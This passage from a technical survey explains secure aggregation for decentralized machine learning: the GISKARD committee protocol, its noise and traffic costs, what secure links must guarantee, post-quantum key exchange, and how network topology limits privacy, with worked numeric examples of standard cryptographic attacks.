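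The Byzantine peer can also give contradictory answers, such as claiming that its value is at most 4 but not at most 8. No check detects the contradiction, but this doesn't help the peer much, because each answer still changes the count by at most one. Whatever the peer does, the result can't be more than half a unit outside the range from 4 to 5.

Narrowing the range that contains a median from width $R$ to width $q$ takes $\log_2(R/q)$ steps, rounded up. Ten steps narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. Peers can search for the medians of all parameters at the same time, using a separate $p$ for each.

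### Passing counts up a tree

The peers arrange their committees in a tree. Each peer sends its answers to one base committee. Several base committees report to a parent committee, and so on up to a single root committee. One step of the search works as follows:

1. The root committee sends $p$ down the tree.
2. Each peer shares its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, with its base committee.
3. The base committee checks that each hidden answer is 0 or 1, replaces any other value with 0, and adds up the answers.
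4. It passes the hidden count to its parent committee, which adds the counts from all the committees below it and passes the sum up in turn.
5. The root committee adds noise to the final count, reveals the result and chooses the next $p$.

Members of a lower committee accept a value of $p$ only if more than a quarter of the committee above has sent it. Fewer than a quarter of the members of the committee above are Byzantine, so the Byzantine members can't get a false value accepted.

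To pass a hidden count upward, each member of the lower committee splits its share into new shares for the members of the parent committee. Suppose the count is 5, shared with the line $5+3x$, so that member A of the lower committee holds 8 and member B holds 11. Their shares together give the count, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. A shares its 8 with the line $8+10x$, and B shares its 11 with $11+4x$. The first member of the parent committee receives 18 and 15, and computes 2 × 18 − 15 = 21. The second receives 28 and 19, and computes 2 × 28 − 19 = 37. These are points on the new line $5+16x$, which hides the same count.

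No member of the parent committee has learned A's or B's share. Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the secret, since they lie on different lines. The full protocol also uses error correction to detect members that pass on a false share.

Each base committee of $m$ members serves roughly $m$ peers, so each member's traffic is on the order of $m^3$ per parameter and search step, compared with $nm^2$ if a single committee served all $n$ peers. The committee size $m$ grows with $n$ because a larger network has more committees that could fail, but the growth is only logarithmic.

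### Noise on the counts

In the example, the counts for 4 and 5 are two and three, so anyone can tell that exactly one peer answered no for 4 and yes for 5. The current version of GISKARD, from October 2026, adds noise to every count to protect individual peers. Each member of the root committee contributes a random number in shared form, and the committee checks the number's bits. The noise from the honest members alone is enough for the intended level of privacy.

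One peer can change a count by at most one, so a single count needs little noise. But training reveals many counts. If $K$ is the number of rounds times the number of parameters times the number of search steps, the noise must have a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{K}{2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the privacy budget in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant in which the losses from repeated releases simply add up.

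Training 100,000 parameters for 100 rounds with ten search steps reveals 100 million counts. With $\rho = 1$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.4 if $\delta$ is one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7,070. This is less than 1% of the largest possible count in a network of a million peers, but seven times the largest possible count in a network of 1,000, where it would make the search useless.

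Touat and colleagues treat errors in the counts as extra Byzantine peers. With a 95% chance that every count stays within the limit, the noise in this example is equivalent to about 47,000 extra Byzantine peers, or 4.7% of a million peers. Byzantine members of the root committee can increase the error by always contributing the largest noise value allowed.

### How many Byzantine peers GISKARD tolerates

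Without noise on the counts, the distance between GISKARD's result and the average of the honest values is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f}}\;s + \frac{q}{2},$$

where $f$ is the number of Byzantine peers, $\lceil n/2\rceil$ is half the number of peers, rounded up, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the honest values. For the five peers in the example, $s$ is 1.48 and the bound is about 2.6. The actual errors were 0.25 when the Byzantine peer always answered no and 0.75 when it always answered yes.

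If $q$ is no larger than $s$, GISKARD also satisfies the robustness inequality from the first section, with

$$\kappa = \frac{2(n-f)}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This gives $\kappa = 4.5$ for five peers, one of them Byzantine, compared with the 7.1 that Allouah and colleagues proved for an ordinary median. The difference comes from a tighter proof rather than a more robust rule. As with the ordinary median, $\kappa$ doesn't approach zero when few peers are Byzantine.

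This proof only requires that Byzantine peers are a minority, but the committees impose a stricter limit of a quarter. Multiplying shares doubles the degree of their polynomial, so a committee with threshold $t$ needs at least $4t+1$ members to correct $t$ false shares of a product. Fewer than a quarter of its members may therefore be Byzantine.

The Byzantine share of the whole network must stay well below the one-quarter limit for a committee, because a random committee can easily contain a larger share of Byzantine members than the network does. In Touat and colleagues' analysis, the required committee size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the network's Byzantine share and that limit. Halving the gap therefore makes committees about four times as large and multiplies each member's traffic by about 64.

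### Traffic per peer

Touat and colleagues compared GISKARD with a design in which all peers compute together, as in SecureDL, and with a single-committee design like that of Franzese and colleagues. All three used the same method to find a median, because ordinary sorting on shares would have made the overhead of the other two even higher.

With 10% of peers Byzantine, the busiest peer in GISKARD handles 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 peers and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million, so its traffic grows only about fivefold when the network grows a thousandfold. The largest reduction compared with using a single committee is 722-fold, with a million peers and 1% of them Byzantine.

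However, these amounts are for the median of a single number, found in ten steps. A model needs one median per parameter in every round, and Touat and colleagues' analysis shows that traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| | 1,000 peers | 1,000,000 peers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic of the busiest peer, one parameter | 392 GB | 1.99 TB |
| Time to transfer it at 1 gigabit per second | 52 minutes | 4.4 hours |
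| Traffic for 100,000 parameters | 39 million GB | 199 million GB |
| Time to transfer it at 1 gigabit per second | 10 years | 50 years |

With these overheads, GISKARD can't train even a small neural network, but it could be practical for computing a few medians across a very large network. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Touat and colleagues concluded that only GISKARD keeps traffic and delay within practical limits for up to a million peers, but that conclusion also referred to a single number.

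The traffic estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the June version, committee sizes were based on a one in 100,000 chance that some committee would have too many Byzantine members, and the estimated traffic was 8.5 gigabytes for 1,000 peers and 77 gigabytes for a million. The October version uses a chance of $2^{-40}$, which requires larger committees and probably explains part of the increase in traffic since June. In the June estimates for a million peers, traffic rose from 3.5 gigabytes with 5% of peers Byzantine to 870 terabytes with 20%.

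All these figures come from a model, and nobody has run GISKARD with a million peers. Touat and colleagues ran the basic operations on one workstation, counted how many numbers each one sends, and multiplied the results by how often each design uses that operation.

Real traffic could be higher if Byzantine peers file complaints about their shares. Traffic per peer grows with the third power of the logarithm of the network's size when there are no complaints, and complaints can raise this to the fifth power.

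The traffic could also be cut. The June model used 32 bytes for every number, although a count of a million peers fits in three. Most of the traffic comes from sharing and checking the answers, and Franzese and colleagues' method of checking many bits at once might reduce it. But even a thousandfold reduction would leave 199,000 gigabytes of traffic per round for a million peers and 100,000 parameters.

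A tree also doesn't reduce total traffic. In the June comparison, a single committee always generated less total traffic than GISKARD, because most peers only sent in their shares. GISKARD's advantage is that it spreads the load so that no peer handles a large part of it.

### Accuracy of the approximate median

In June, Touat and colleagues also tested how well models train with this kind of median. They used 100 peers, 25 of them Byzantine, each with a different mix of image categories. On MNIST, accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy with other robust rules under all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was up to 2.7 points lower under IPM and ALIE. With false labels, it was 0.8 points higher than with an ordinary median.

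On MNIST, the models did no better than guessing with six or fewer search steps. With seven to nine, accuracy depended on the attack, and with ten or more, it was close to that of training without an attack.

These tests support using an approximate median, but they didn't cover the full protocol. The peers computed the median on unprotected values, without committees or privacy noise. Committees couldn't have worked under the same conditions because a quarter of the peers were Byzantine, so random committees would often have exceeded the limit on Byzantine members.

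### Committees with a coordinating server

Committees become more practical if a server coordinates them and no rule has to compare updates. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) divides users into many small committees that work in parallel. Each user secret-shares its training data, instead of an update, with one committee, which computes the gradients on the shares. The server then combines the results from all the committees.

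On MNIST, each user needs less than 0.7 seconds of computing time per training step, or less than 0.35 seconds if everyone follows the protocol. The system supports more than a million users. But as in EIFFeL, harmful gradients are still included in the total if they satisfy a fixed rule, such as a limit on length. Malicious users can also force the protocol to stop. Only the server receives the total and holds the model. This deliberately protects its owner's intellectual property, but it defeats the purpose of decentralized learning.

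### Corrupting a committee after the draw

The committee size calculations and GISKARD's security proof both assume that the attacker can't take over more peers after the committees are drawn. This assumption is especially important because the peers set up the tree once and use it for the whole training run, so an attacker has plenty of time to find out who is on each committee and hack or bribe its members.

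Such an attacker needs very few peers. In a committee of 100, any 25 members can pool their shares and read the hidden answers of every peer the committee serves. In a network of a million, those 25 members are 0.0025% of all peers, although the protocol is meant to tolerate almost a quarter of peers being Byzantine.

The answers reveal most about values close to the median. In the five-peer example, they narrow one peer's value of 5 to between 4 and 5, but show only that another peer's value of 2 is at most 4. An attacker that controls enough of the root committee can also falsify the counts and so choose the result for every parameter.

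Attackers may also be able to manipulate the committee draw, which the calculated committee sizes assume is completely random. GISKARD's method for agreeing on a random seed guarantees only that about two thirds of the seed's bits are random. If attackers can choose the remaining bits after seeing the random ones, they could try many seeds and pick the one that gives them the most favourable tree.

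Electing a new committee in every round, as Franzese and colleagues do, leaves an attacker much less time to take over its members, but some danger remains because peers must know who the members are before sending them shares. Keeping the members' identities secret would require a way to encrypt shares for an unknown recipient. Members should also delete their shares immediately after use, or an attacker could take over an old committee later and recover the updates from past rounds.

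## What secure links must provide

A secure link hides the content of messages, proves who sent them and exposes any alteration. Most internet software gets these properties from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. Decentralized learning also needs messages to arrive in time and broadcasts to look the same to every receiver, which TLS doesn't guarantee. With all five properties, a dishonest receiver can still publish a secret share sent to it.

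### Confidentiality

In the additive example, A, B and C hold 5, 8 and 3 and compute modulo 97. A splits its 5 into shares, keeps 40, and sends 71 to B and 88 to C. It receives 20 from B and 61 from C, and announces the sum of the shares it holds, 24. An eavesdropper on the links never sees the 40, but can work it out by subtracting the two shares that A received from A's announcement:

$$24 - 20 - 61 = -57 = 40 \mod 97.$$

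Adding the two shares that A sent gives A's number:

$$40 + 71 + 88 = 199 = 5 \mod 97.$$

The same calculation gives B's 8 and C's 3. A larger network doesn't make this harder, since the messages on A's own links are always enough to recover A's number. With Shamir shares, the eavesdropper needs even fewer messages, because any $t+1$ of the shares that A sends reveal its number.

Some messages can be public. Peers can announce their sums openly unless they want to hide the total from outsiders. When they multiply with a Beaver triple, they can also reveal the difference $x-a$, but they must keep the shares of $a$ secret.

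Peers can send masked updates and public keys unencrypted, but they must encrypt the Shamir shares of mask keys and self-mask seeds. An eavesdropper who collects enough of these shares can unmask a peer's update, even if no peer has dropped out.

### Sender authentication

Masking depends on peers knowing whose public key they are using. In the earlier key agreement, A and B published 8 and 19, computed with the base 5 modulo 23, and both arrived at the secret 2. Now suppose an attacker can replace messages on the link. It picks the private key 3, computes $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$, and sends 10 to each peer as the other's public key.

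- A computes $10^6 \bmod 23 = 6$. The attacker gets the same number from A's public key, since $8^3 \bmod 23 = 6$.
- B computes $10^{15} \bmod 23 = 5$. The attacker gets the same number from B's public key, since $19^3 \bmod 23 = 5$.

A and B now each share a secret with the attacker and none with each other. This gives the attacker only one of A's two masks, so it does the same on the link between A and C. Suppose the four secrets produce these masks:

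| Link | Mask the attacker shares with A | Mask the attacker shares with the other peer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 44 | 51 |
| A and C | 12 | 66 |

A sends 5 + 44 + 12 = 61. The attacker subtracts the two masks and learns that A holds 5. It then sends B and C the message they expect from A, 5 + 51 + 66 = 25 modulo 97. B's message is 71 and C's is 17, so the total is still 16. The attacker changes the masks on the messages to A in the same way, and nobody notices. It could also replace A's 5 with 55, and A would seem to have sent a false update.

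Encrypting the link wouldn't help if A set up the encryption with the attacker instead of B. The usual defence is for each peer to sign its public key with a long-term private key. The other peers use a public-key infrastructure (PKI) to look up which long-term public key belongs to whom. To impersonate B, the attacker would then need B's signature on the number 10.

Allouah and colleagues rely on a public key infrastructure for the seeds in CafCor, the method that adds noise in cancelling pairs. Participants agree on seeds in a single encrypted round before training, so an impostor in that round would know the pairwise noise for the whole run. Each participant's own noise would still partly protect their updates, but if the method used full-range masks instead, the updates would be fully exposed.

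Authentication doesn't detect false updates. If C reports 53 instead of 3, its signature proves only that the message came from C.

### Integrity

Encryption alone doesn't prevent alteration. Suppose A encrypts the share 71 for B by adding 30, a secret number only they know. A sends 71 + 30 = 4 modulo 97. An attacker who knows neither number adds 50 and passes on 54. B subtracts 30 and gets 24 instead of 71. B's announcement then rises from 21 to 71, and the total from 16 to 66. Some widely used ciphers, including AES in counter mode, have the same weakness if peers use them without authentication. TLS adds an authentication tag to each message, so B would reject the altered one.

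A valid tag doesn't prove that a message is new, so an attacker could record a share in one round and resend it in the next. TLS prevents outsiders from doing this by numbering the messages within a connection. Li and colleagues, who designed the consensus-based protocol EByFTVeS, warn that compromised participants may also replay old shares when the others try to recover a secret. TLS can't prevent this, because each participant sends the old share over its own link. The others can detect the replay only if the dealer's signature or commitment covers the round number as well as the share.

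Error correction can repair altered Shamir shares, but a share altered on an honest peer's link counts toward the same limit as a false share from a Byzantine peer. If error correction can handle 33 false shares out of 100 and 20 Byzantine peers send false shares, an attacker only has to alter the shares of 14 honest peers to exceed the limit.

### Timely delivery

In protocols that run in rounds, peers need a deadline after which they stop waiting. Touat and colleagues assume that GISKARD, their committee protocol, runs on a synchronous network, where every message from an honest peer arrives within a known time. If an attacker blocks an honest peer's messages, that peer looks just like a Byzantine peer that stays silent.

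In the earlier GISKARD example, four honest peers held 2, 4, 5 and 6, a Byzantine peer always answered no, and the search for the median ended at 4.5. If the committees count a missing answer as no, as they do an invalid one, an attacker can move the result to 5.5 by cutting off the peer that holds 2. The result is the same as if two of the five peers were Byzantine, and the attacker doesn't need to break encryption or steal keys.

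EByFTVeS makes a weaker assumption, partial synchrony, which means that after some unknown time, all messages between honest peers arrive within a fixed delay. Until then, an attacker may delay or delete messages. Training may stall during this period, but honest peers never commit to conflicting records.

The weak point is the leader, the peer that assembles each round's record. If the other peers don't receive the leader's messages in time, they vote to replace it, so an attacker can remove an honest leader by delaying its messages. Short deadlines make this easier, but long ones let a Byzantine leader delay the round longer. Even once messages arrive reliably, the peers may have to replace as many as $f$ Byzantine leaders before they reach an honest one.

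### Consistent broadcast

Secure links between pairs of peers keep messages encrypted, authentic and unaltered, but they don't stop a peer from telling two others different things. With Feldman's check values, A shares its secret 5 using the line $5+3x$ and publishes $16^5 = 221$ and $16^3 = 206$ modulo 389. Suppose A sends B these two numbers and the share 11, but sends C the numbers 365 and 206 and the share 29, which belong to the line $20+3x$. Each share passes the check against the numbers sent with it. If B and C combine their shares, they get the secret 72, which A never committed to.

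A consistent broadcast gives every honest peer the same message. Peers need it for commitments, complaints about shares and lists of who took part in a round. If there is no server, they also need it for masked updates, because otherwise they may compute different totals.

Brave, by Xu and colleagues, computes a trimmed mean by masked comparison. It broadcasts messages through a consensus protocol in which peers vote on each message before accepting it. Peers send the masked numbers for comparisons over ordinary links instead, because the owner of a number must not see the version sent to everyone else.

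In EByFTVeS, even the encrypted shares go through consensus, so every peer gets a copy of all of them.

### How many Byzantine peers the links allow

The number of Byzantine peers that a protocol can tolerate depends on what the links provide. With secure links and timely delivery, the BGW protocol tolerates 33 out of 100. If broadcast is also available, Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol tolerates 49, with a tiny chance of failure. Signatures can provide the broadcast if delivery is timely. Peers forward the messages they received, and two conflicting messages signed by the same peer prove that it cheated.

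Signatures can't replace timely delivery. If $f$ peers may stay silent and messages may be late, a peer can wait for only $n-f$ answers. With 49 Byzantine peers out of 100, it would have to act on 51 answers. Two groups of 51 peers may share only two members, and those two could both be Byzantine and have told each group something different. With 33 Byzantine peers, the groups have 67 members and share at least 34, so at least one honest peer belongs to both. The consistency proof for EByFTVeS uses this overlap argument.

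### What six protocols assume

| Protocol | Secrecy | Sender authentication | Delivery | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISKARD | TLS | PKI | Within a known time | Agreement protocol for the random seed |
| Franzese and colleagues | Secure links between all peers | Authenticated links | Peers stay online | Needed to elect the committee |
| EByFTVeS | Shares encrypted with receivers' public keys | Links tied to public identities | Within a fixed delay, but only after an unknown time | Consensus for all messages |
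| CafCor | One encrypted round for seeds | PKI | Rounds run by a server | Not needed, because the server combines all messages |
| SecureDL | Not in the threat model | Not in the threat model | Not in the threat model | Not in the threat model |
| Brave | Nobody can read others' messages | Nobody can intercept others' messages | Synchronous network | Consensus for commitments, comparison results and masked updates |

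SecureDL, by Ghavamipour and colleagues, sends additive shares of every update, but its threat model covers only honest-but-curious and Byzantine peers. An implementation would need encrypted and authenticated links between all peers to protect the shares from outsiders. Brave, by Xu and colleagues, needs such links even more, because a single eavesdropper can recover a peer's number from three messages. The Brave paper leaves the effect of link delays to future work.

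EByFTVeS has the most realistic network model of the six, because its attacker can read, delay and delete messages. But it also assumes that links are reliable. Training can continue only if the attacker eventually stops deleting messages between honest peers, or if the peers resend them until they arrive.

### Encrypting only the first message

Secret sharing needs encrypted links in every round. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation* (2020), Li, Heusdens and Christensen argue that this is too demanding for algorithms that exchange many messages, especially on phones and sensors. Their method, subspace perturbation, needs encryption only once.

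It works with algorithms in which peers exchange auxiliary numbers, written $z$, that push neighbouring models towards agreement. In each round, peer $i$ chooses its parameters $w_i$ so that

$$\nabla f_i(w_i) + \sum_{j} B_{i|j}\, z_{i|j} + \rho\, d_i\, w_i = 0.$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's error on the peer's data, $d_i$ is its number of neighbours, $\rho$ is a public constant, and each $B_{i|j}$ is a plus or minus sign. Anyone who knows $w_i$ and all the $z$ values can solve this for the gradient.

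Peers therefore pick the starting values of $z$ at random from a wide range and send them encrypted. In the version that *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* describes, they then send only the changes in $z$, without encryption. The receiver adds each change to the starting value, which the eavesdropper doesn't know.

Suppose A, B and C use this method to average their numbers. A's number is 5, so its error is half the squared distance between $w$ and 5, and the gradient is $w-5$. With two neighbours and $\rho = 1/2$, the equation becomes $2w - 5 + S = 0$, where $S$ is the sum of A's $z$ values with their signs. If $S$ starts at 15, A's first $w$ is −5. An eavesdropper who knows this $w$ learns only that A's number is $S-10$, and $S$ could be almost anything.

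The random starting values don't change the final result. Li and colleagues show that part of the $z$ values never converges but doesn't affect the solution. Palanciyan notes that this part exists only if the network has at least as many links as peers. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimisation using Stochastic PDMM* (2023) extends the method to peers that update at different times, with at least as much privacy.

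The protection is weaker than new masks in every round would give. The unknown starting values add the same amount to the equation each time, so an eavesdropper who knows the models can subtract one round's equation from the next and learn exactly how the gradient changed. If it learns one gradient, it can work out all the others.

The unencrypted messages still need authentication. The receiver adds up the changes, so one altered or missing message makes the two peers' records of $z$ differ for the rest of training. The method was designed to protect against curious peers and eavesdroppers, not Byzantine peers.

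Avoiding encryption saves little time on ordinary computers. A modern processor can encrypt more than a gigabyte per second, so encrypting a 4-megabyte update takes a few milliseconds. The saving matters more on small sensors.

### Perfect secrecy over TLS

Shamir's scheme gives perfect secrecy, but TLS hides messages only from attackers who can't break its encryption. An attacker who breaks it can read all the shares sent over the links and recover the updates.

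Touat and colleagues aim for perfect, information-theoretic confidentiality in GISKARD, but they also assume TLS and an attacker with limited computing power. Secret sharing still gives perfect secrecy against peers that use only the shares they receive, but only TLS protects the shares from anyone who records the links.

Perfectly secret links would need keys as long as the messages. In the earlier comparison, where each of 100 peers sent 396 megabytes of shares per round, each peer would need about 40 gigabytes of random keys for 100 rounds, delivered in advance by another secure route.

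### Recorded traffic

An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later if it steals the keys or breaks the encryption. This matters for data that stay sensitive for decades, such as medical records.

Forward secrecy protects recorded messages against later theft of keys. *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) defines it to mean that an attacker who records a session, and later obtains both parties' long-term secrets and anything else they kept, still can't distinguish the session's key from a random one. Peers can achieve this by using new Diffie-Hellman keys for each session and deleting them afterwards. Once A and B have deleted their private keys, 6 and 15, a thief who steals their signing keys can impersonate them in future but can't recover their old shared secret, 2.

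EByFTVeS doesn't appear to have forward secrecy. Each participant gets one key pair during set-up, and dealers encrypt all shares with these keys. The encrypted shares go into the common record, so every participant already has a copy of them all. Anyone who later obtains enough participants' private keys can recover the updates from every past round.

CafCor's seeds also last for the whole run, so a stolen seed reveals all the noise that two participants have shared. The participants could protect past rounds by replacing the seed with its hash after every round and deleting the old one.

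### Quantum computers

Forward secrecy doesn't help if the key exchange can be broken. A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute private keys from recorded public keys. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (August 2026) notes that no computer capable of this exists yet, but that attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later, a threat known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

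The US standards agency NIST finalized a replacement, ML-KEM, in August 2024. In this key encapsulation mechanism, A sends B a public key. B uses it to create a random secret and an encrypted copy, then sends the copy to A, who decrypts it with the matching private key. ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of solving a variant of the learning-with-errors problem.

*Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this problem for much less time than they have studied elliptic curves. Many systems therefore use a hybrid, which runs both ML-KEM and Diffie-Hellman and derives one key from the two results. The link stays secure as long as either method does. Hybrids are already standardized for TLS, Secure Shell and Internet Key Exchange. A version of TLS with ML-KEM alone was still being specified in August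 2026.

The extra data and delay are small. ML-KEM-768, the medium-sized version, has a public key of 1,184 bytes and an encrypted secret of 1,088 bytes. *Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN* (2026) found that setting up an encrypted connection in a mobile network took 3 to 5 milliseconds longer. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (2026) already uses ML-KEM-768 in a design with a central server.

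Post-quantum links don't fully protect protocols that use Diffie-Hellman to create masks. Without a server, every peer receives all the public keys and masked updates. A peer that stores them could use a future quantum computer to find the pairwise secrets and remove the masks, even if every link used ML-KEM. Secret sharing over ML-KEM links doesn't have this problem, because each peer receives only its own shares.

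Masking protocols would therefore need ML-KEM for their own key agreement. With Diffie-Hellman, each peer publishes only one public key, but ML-KEM also requires a separate encrypted secret for each pair of peers. For 100 peers, this adds about 170 kilobytes per peer per round, compared with 396 megabytes of masked updates.

Recovery from dropouts would also have to change. If C drops out, rebuilding its ML-KEM key recovers only the secrets that others created for C, not those that C created for them. C could solve this by generating both its key and its random choices from a single seed and making Shamir shares of that seed.

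Commitments differ in how well they would withstand a quantum computer. Such a computer could recover A's 5 directly from Feldman's check values by finding which power of 16 gives 221. EByFTVeS stores such values in its common record. A Pedersen commitment would still hide its value, although a peer with a quantum computer could change the value it had committed to. That change would come too late to affect a finished training run. Forged signatures would also come too late, so replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing key exchange.

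### Who issues the keys

Someone has to vouch that a public key belongs to B. If an outside organisation does this for everyone, the peers again depend on a trusted party. The organisation could certify its own key in B's name and read or alter messages as in the example above, though with forward secrecy it can attack only new sessions. A small group of hospitals or banks can avoid this risk by checking each other's keys in person, but this isn't possible in a network of a million strangers.

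A PKI also doesn't necessarily stop one attacker from registering many identities (a Sybil attack). In a network with 100 honest peers, an attacker with 34 identities controls more than a quarter of the peers, which is the limit for GISKARD, and an attacker with 50 controls a third. If all the other peers in A's sum belong to the attacker, the attacker can work out A's number from the total.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) suggests that decentralized learning could resist a form of this attack because nobody would control who takes part. That resistance is doubtful in open networks, where anyone can join under several names. The limits on Byzantine peers mean little unless the issuer checks that each identity belongs to a different person or organisation.

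An attacker can also steal a peer's signing key and send updates and shares in the peer's name, so a security analysis has to count that peer as Byzantine even if its owner is honest. The owner can revoke the key, but the attacker can keep using it with any peer that hasn't learned of the revocation, and has longer to do so if it can block the announcement.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

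TLS doesn't hide who sends data to whom, when, or how much, so an observer could identify the members of a committee from their traffic. In the earlier example with 1,000 peers and 100,000 parameters, each of the 46 committee members received 800 megabytes of shares per round, while each ordinary peer sent about 37 megabytes and received only the result.

Traffic can also reveal the results of a hidden test. If SecureDL's peers rescale only the updates that pass the filter, an eavesdropper can estimate how many passed from the extra messages, without decrypting anything. Peers can prevent this by carrying out the same steps for rejected updates and discarding the results, though this adds traffic.

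## How the pattern of links limits privacy and robustness

Peers that communicate only with their neighbours need fewer secure links, but they depend more on who those neighbours are. Some patterns of links expose a peer's number under any protocol that computes an exact sum, and others prevent honest peers from identifying which neighbours are sending false information.

### When an eavesdropper misses one link

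An eavesdropper that reads every link in the additive example recovers all three numbers. If it can read every link except the one between A and B, it still sees the shares that C exchanged with the other two (88 from A, 52 from B, 61 to A and 14 to B) and the three announcements (24, 21 and 68).

This is enough to work out C's number. The share C kept is 68 − 88 − 52 = 25 modulo 97, so C's number is 61 + 14 + 25 = 3 modulo 97.

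The eavesdropper learns less about A and B, only the sum of their numbers. Each announcement equals the peer's own number, plus the shares it received, minus the shares it sent. Removing the shares it knows leaves the eavesdropper with 24 − 61 + 88 = 51 for A and 21 − 14 + 52 = 59 for B. The 51 is A's number plus an unknown random number, and the 59 is B's number minus the same random number. Adding them gives 13, the total of A's 5 and B's 8, but every way of splitting the 13 between A and B fits equally well.

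Pairwise masks give the same result. If an attacker knows C's masks, 70 and 17, but not the mask of 30 that A and B share, it learns C's value of 3 and the total of 13.

Removing the peers an attacker controls and the links it can read from a larger network leaves one or more connected groups of peers, and the attacker learns only each group's total. To hide everything except their overall total from an eavesdropper, 100 honest peers therefore need only 99 links it can't read, provided those links connect them all. In practice they have to encrypt all their links, because they don't know which ones the eavesdropper can reach.

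### Corrupt peers that split the network

Suppose A, B, C, D and E form a chain and hold the values 5, 8, 3, 6 and 4. C is curious, and every message between the two sides of the chain passes through it. If the peers compute the exact total, 26, C also learns that A and B hold 13 between them and that D and E hold 10.

Palanciyan states the general result that if corrupt peers cut the honest ones into separate groups, an exact sum reveals each group's subtotal. Li, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Adaptive Differentially Quantized Subspace Perturbation (ADQSP)*. They cite Amos Beimel's *On private computation in incomplete networks*, first published in 2005, which studies what peers can compute privately when some links are missing.

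Encryption can't prevent this leak, as the chain shows. Suppose a subtotal of 13 for A and B could produce the same messages on the link between B and C as a subtotal of 14. D and E would then receive the same messages from C in both cases and compute the same grand total, which would be wrong in one of them. So if the protocol is always correct, the messages that C sees must determine the subtotal.

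How much a subtotal reveals about one peer depends on the size of the group. Li and colleagues measure the leak as mutual information, the number of bits that the subtotal reveals about the peer's number. For $M$ honest peers whose numbers follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, it comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{M}{M-1}$$

bits. That is half a bit in a group of two and 0.08 bits in a group of ten, while a peer on its own loses everything. These figures are for a single number, and an update may contain millions.

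*Lightweight Trustworthy Distributed Clustering* (2025) also finds that the leak shrinks as the group grows, and relies on an honest majority to keep groups large. An honest majority isn't always enough, because if every peer is linked only to one central hub, a curious hub isolates all of them.

Additive sharing among neighbours reveals no more than these subtotals. In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, peers exchange encrypted shares only with their neighbours, then average the sums of their shares without encryption. Their own method, ADQSP, gives the same protection by encrypting only the starting values, as subspace perturbation does. It also rounds later messages to reduce traffic.

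The rounding can also avoid the impossibility result, which applies only to exact sums. If the rounding steps stay above a minimum size, the average is slightly wrong, but the rounding error gives a peer some protection even when all the others collude. If the steps shrink towards zero, the average becomes exact and the subtotals leak.

### Withstanding any group of colluders

Designers don't know in advance which peers will collude, so they have to consider every possible group. For privacy against up to $t$ colluding peers, *Preserving Statistical Privacy in Distributed Optimization* (Gupta, Gade and colleagues, 2020) requires the network to stay connected when any $t$ peers are removed, a property called $(t+1)$-vertex connectivity. A ring meets this condition for $t=1$, but a chain doesn't.

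The function-sharing protocol has two phases. First, neighbours exchange random vectors and combine them into masks $u_i$ that sum to zero across the network, as in pairwise masking. Each peer then adds $u_i^T x$ to its error function, where $x$ denotes the model's parameters, and the peers train as usual. The extra term shifts each peer's gradients by $u_i$ but doesn't change the final model.

The strength of the protection depends on the honest part of the network. The protocol limits how well colluders can distinguish two sets of honest inputs with the same total, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means a stricter limit:

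$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{4\sigma^2\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random vectors and $\mu$ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest peers' network. If one of ten peers in a ring is curious, the other nine form a chain with $\mu \approx 0.12$. In a fully connected network, $\mu$ would be 9, so the ring needs about 75 times the noise variance for the same guarantee.

The privacy guarantee covers only the constant part of a peer's gradient, because the shift is the same in every round. The analysis assumes that colluders already know the rest. It also assumes convex error functions, which neural networks don't have. The guarantee doesn't cover eavesdroppers, although encrypting the first phase would probably help against them.

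Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) require a much weaker condition for privacy in *Detailed Derivations of "A Privacy-Preserving Finite-Time Push-Sum based Gradient Method"*. A peer is private against colluding peers if at least one of its neighbours is outside their group. It is private against an eavesdropper if the eavesdropper misses at least one link to or from the peer. In the example where the eavesdropper reads only some of the links, A and B meet this condition and C doesn't.

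The method uses push-sum, an averaging technique that also works over one-way links. Each peer splits its value into two parts and passes on only one. The peer chooses random weights for its first messages and fixed weights after that, so the privacy proof depends on the eavesdropper missing a link in the first step.

The condition is weaker because it guarantees less privacy. Chen and colleagues count a number as private if the attacker can't confine it to any finite range, so the attacker may still learn the total of A and B and consider some values far more likely than others. The proof treats colluders and eavesdroppers separately, so it doesn't cover an attacker that is both. The paper is also inconsistent about what attackers know, because it defines them as knowing the network's layout but then assumes that peers don't know it.

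### Shamir shares for neighbours

*Network Consensus with Privacy* (Zhang, Timoudas and Dahleh, 2021) uses Shamir's scheme in a network where peers communicate only with their neighbours. Each peer makes shares of its number with a polynomial of degree $p$ and sends each neighbour a different share, so up to $p$ colluding neighbours learn nothing about the number. An eavesdropper on $p$ of the peer's links also learns nothing about it.

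In each round, the peers do the following:

1. Each pair of neighbours agrees on a random point for their link, different from the points on their other links.
2. They send each other the values of their polynomials at that point, and each moves its own value towards the other's.
3. Each peer fits a new polynomial of degree $p$ to its values at all the points. The constant term is its new number.

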